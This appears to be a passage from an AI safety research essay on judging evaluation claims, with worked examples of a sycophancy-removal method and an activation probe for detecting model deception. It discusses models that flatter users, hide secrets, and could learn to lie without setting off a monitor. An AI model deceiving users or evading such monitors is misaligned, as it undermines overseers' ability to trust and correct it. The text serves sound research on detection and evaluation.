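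All this makes some kinds of human work less valuable. When a problem has good benchmarks, agents can try hundreds of methods in two days, and Chen's group found that starting them from a human idea didn't help. People can probably contribute more by working out how to measure failures that have no benchmark yet. Chen and colleagues mention new or rare failures, and ones that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Besides Ren's question of whether better models will solve a problem, researchers therefore need to ask whether cheap agents will solve it once someone has built the test.

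Checking also becomes more important when ideas are easier to produce. Suppose again that two in 100 new defenses work and that evaluations catch four out of five of the rest. If agents propose 10,000 defenses instead of 100, about 1,960 bad ones will pass along with 200 good ones. The proportion hasn't changed, but people now have more than 2,000 apparent successes to sort through instead of about 22.

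### Two proposals under the same rules

The table shows how the rules apply to two hypothetical claims. One team says its training method removes a model's habit of flattering users. Another says its probe, which reads a model's internal activations, detects when the model is deceiving someone.

| Question | Training method against flattery | Probe for deception |
|---|---|---|
| What is the work for? | Improving a product, or learning whether training removes a habit or hides it | Raising alarms about a deployed model, or learning how models represent lies |
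| What is a simple, measurable version? | Does the model keep a correct answer when the user disagrees? | Does the probe react when a model denies knowing a key that it was trained to hide? |
| Will better models solve it anyway? | Probably not, judging by the models of 2024 | Unknown, so the team should test models of different ability |
| Must it withstand a search for its errors? | Only if the claim covers people who try to bring the habit back | Yes, if developers train a model against the probe |

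Lower flattery on the team's own benchmark would be weak evidence that the training method works. Stronger evidence would be an improvement on a benchmark the team hadn't used, in long conversations and in a larger model, as in Chen's study. The model should also change its answer when the user is right, since a model that never did so would pass a test that checked only for flattery.

To claim that the habit is gone, the team would need to show that it stays away. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that an ability which seems absent may only be hidden, and later tests of unlearning found exactly that. The team could train the treated model and an untreated copy further on the same harmless data, then measure how much of the improvement disappears:

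$$\text{share lost} = \frac{F_{\text{treated, after}} - F_{\text{treated, before}}}{F_{\text{untreated, after}} - F_{\text{treated, before}}}$$

Suppose a method meant to remove flattery leaves a model flattering the user in 5% of test conversations, compared with 40% for an untreated model. If later training raises the treated model's rate to 33% while the untreated model's stays at 40%, the method has lost 28 of its 35 points of improvement, or 80%. The team could decide beforehand to drop the claim of removal if the method loses more than half its improvement. The method might still be useful to a company that controls all later training and can repeat the treatment. If the improvement never extends beyond the benchmarks the team tuned it on, the project should end.

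To build and test the probe, the team needs cases in which the model is known to be lying. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend planting hidden behavior in models to check whether detectors find it. The team could train several models to hide different secrets by different methods, build the probe on some and test it on the others. The team should also include models that sincerely repeat something false, because a probe that reacts to every false statement detects errors rather than deception.

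The false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of a million answers are deceptive, it flags 95 of them along with about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged answers are deceptive. The probe could still be useful for choosing which answers to review, but not for blocking answers automatically.

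Rando and colleagues compare methods that look for bad behavior in a model's internal signals, such as probes, to the detectors of adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. An outside team should therefore try to train a model that lies without setting off the probe. If that takes little effort, developers should not use the probe in training, where a model could learn the same evasion. They could still use it to monitor models that were never trained against it. But if the probe misses planted lies of a new kind even when nobody has tried to evade it, the team should stop, because it has no reason to expect the probe to catch a lie that nobody planted.
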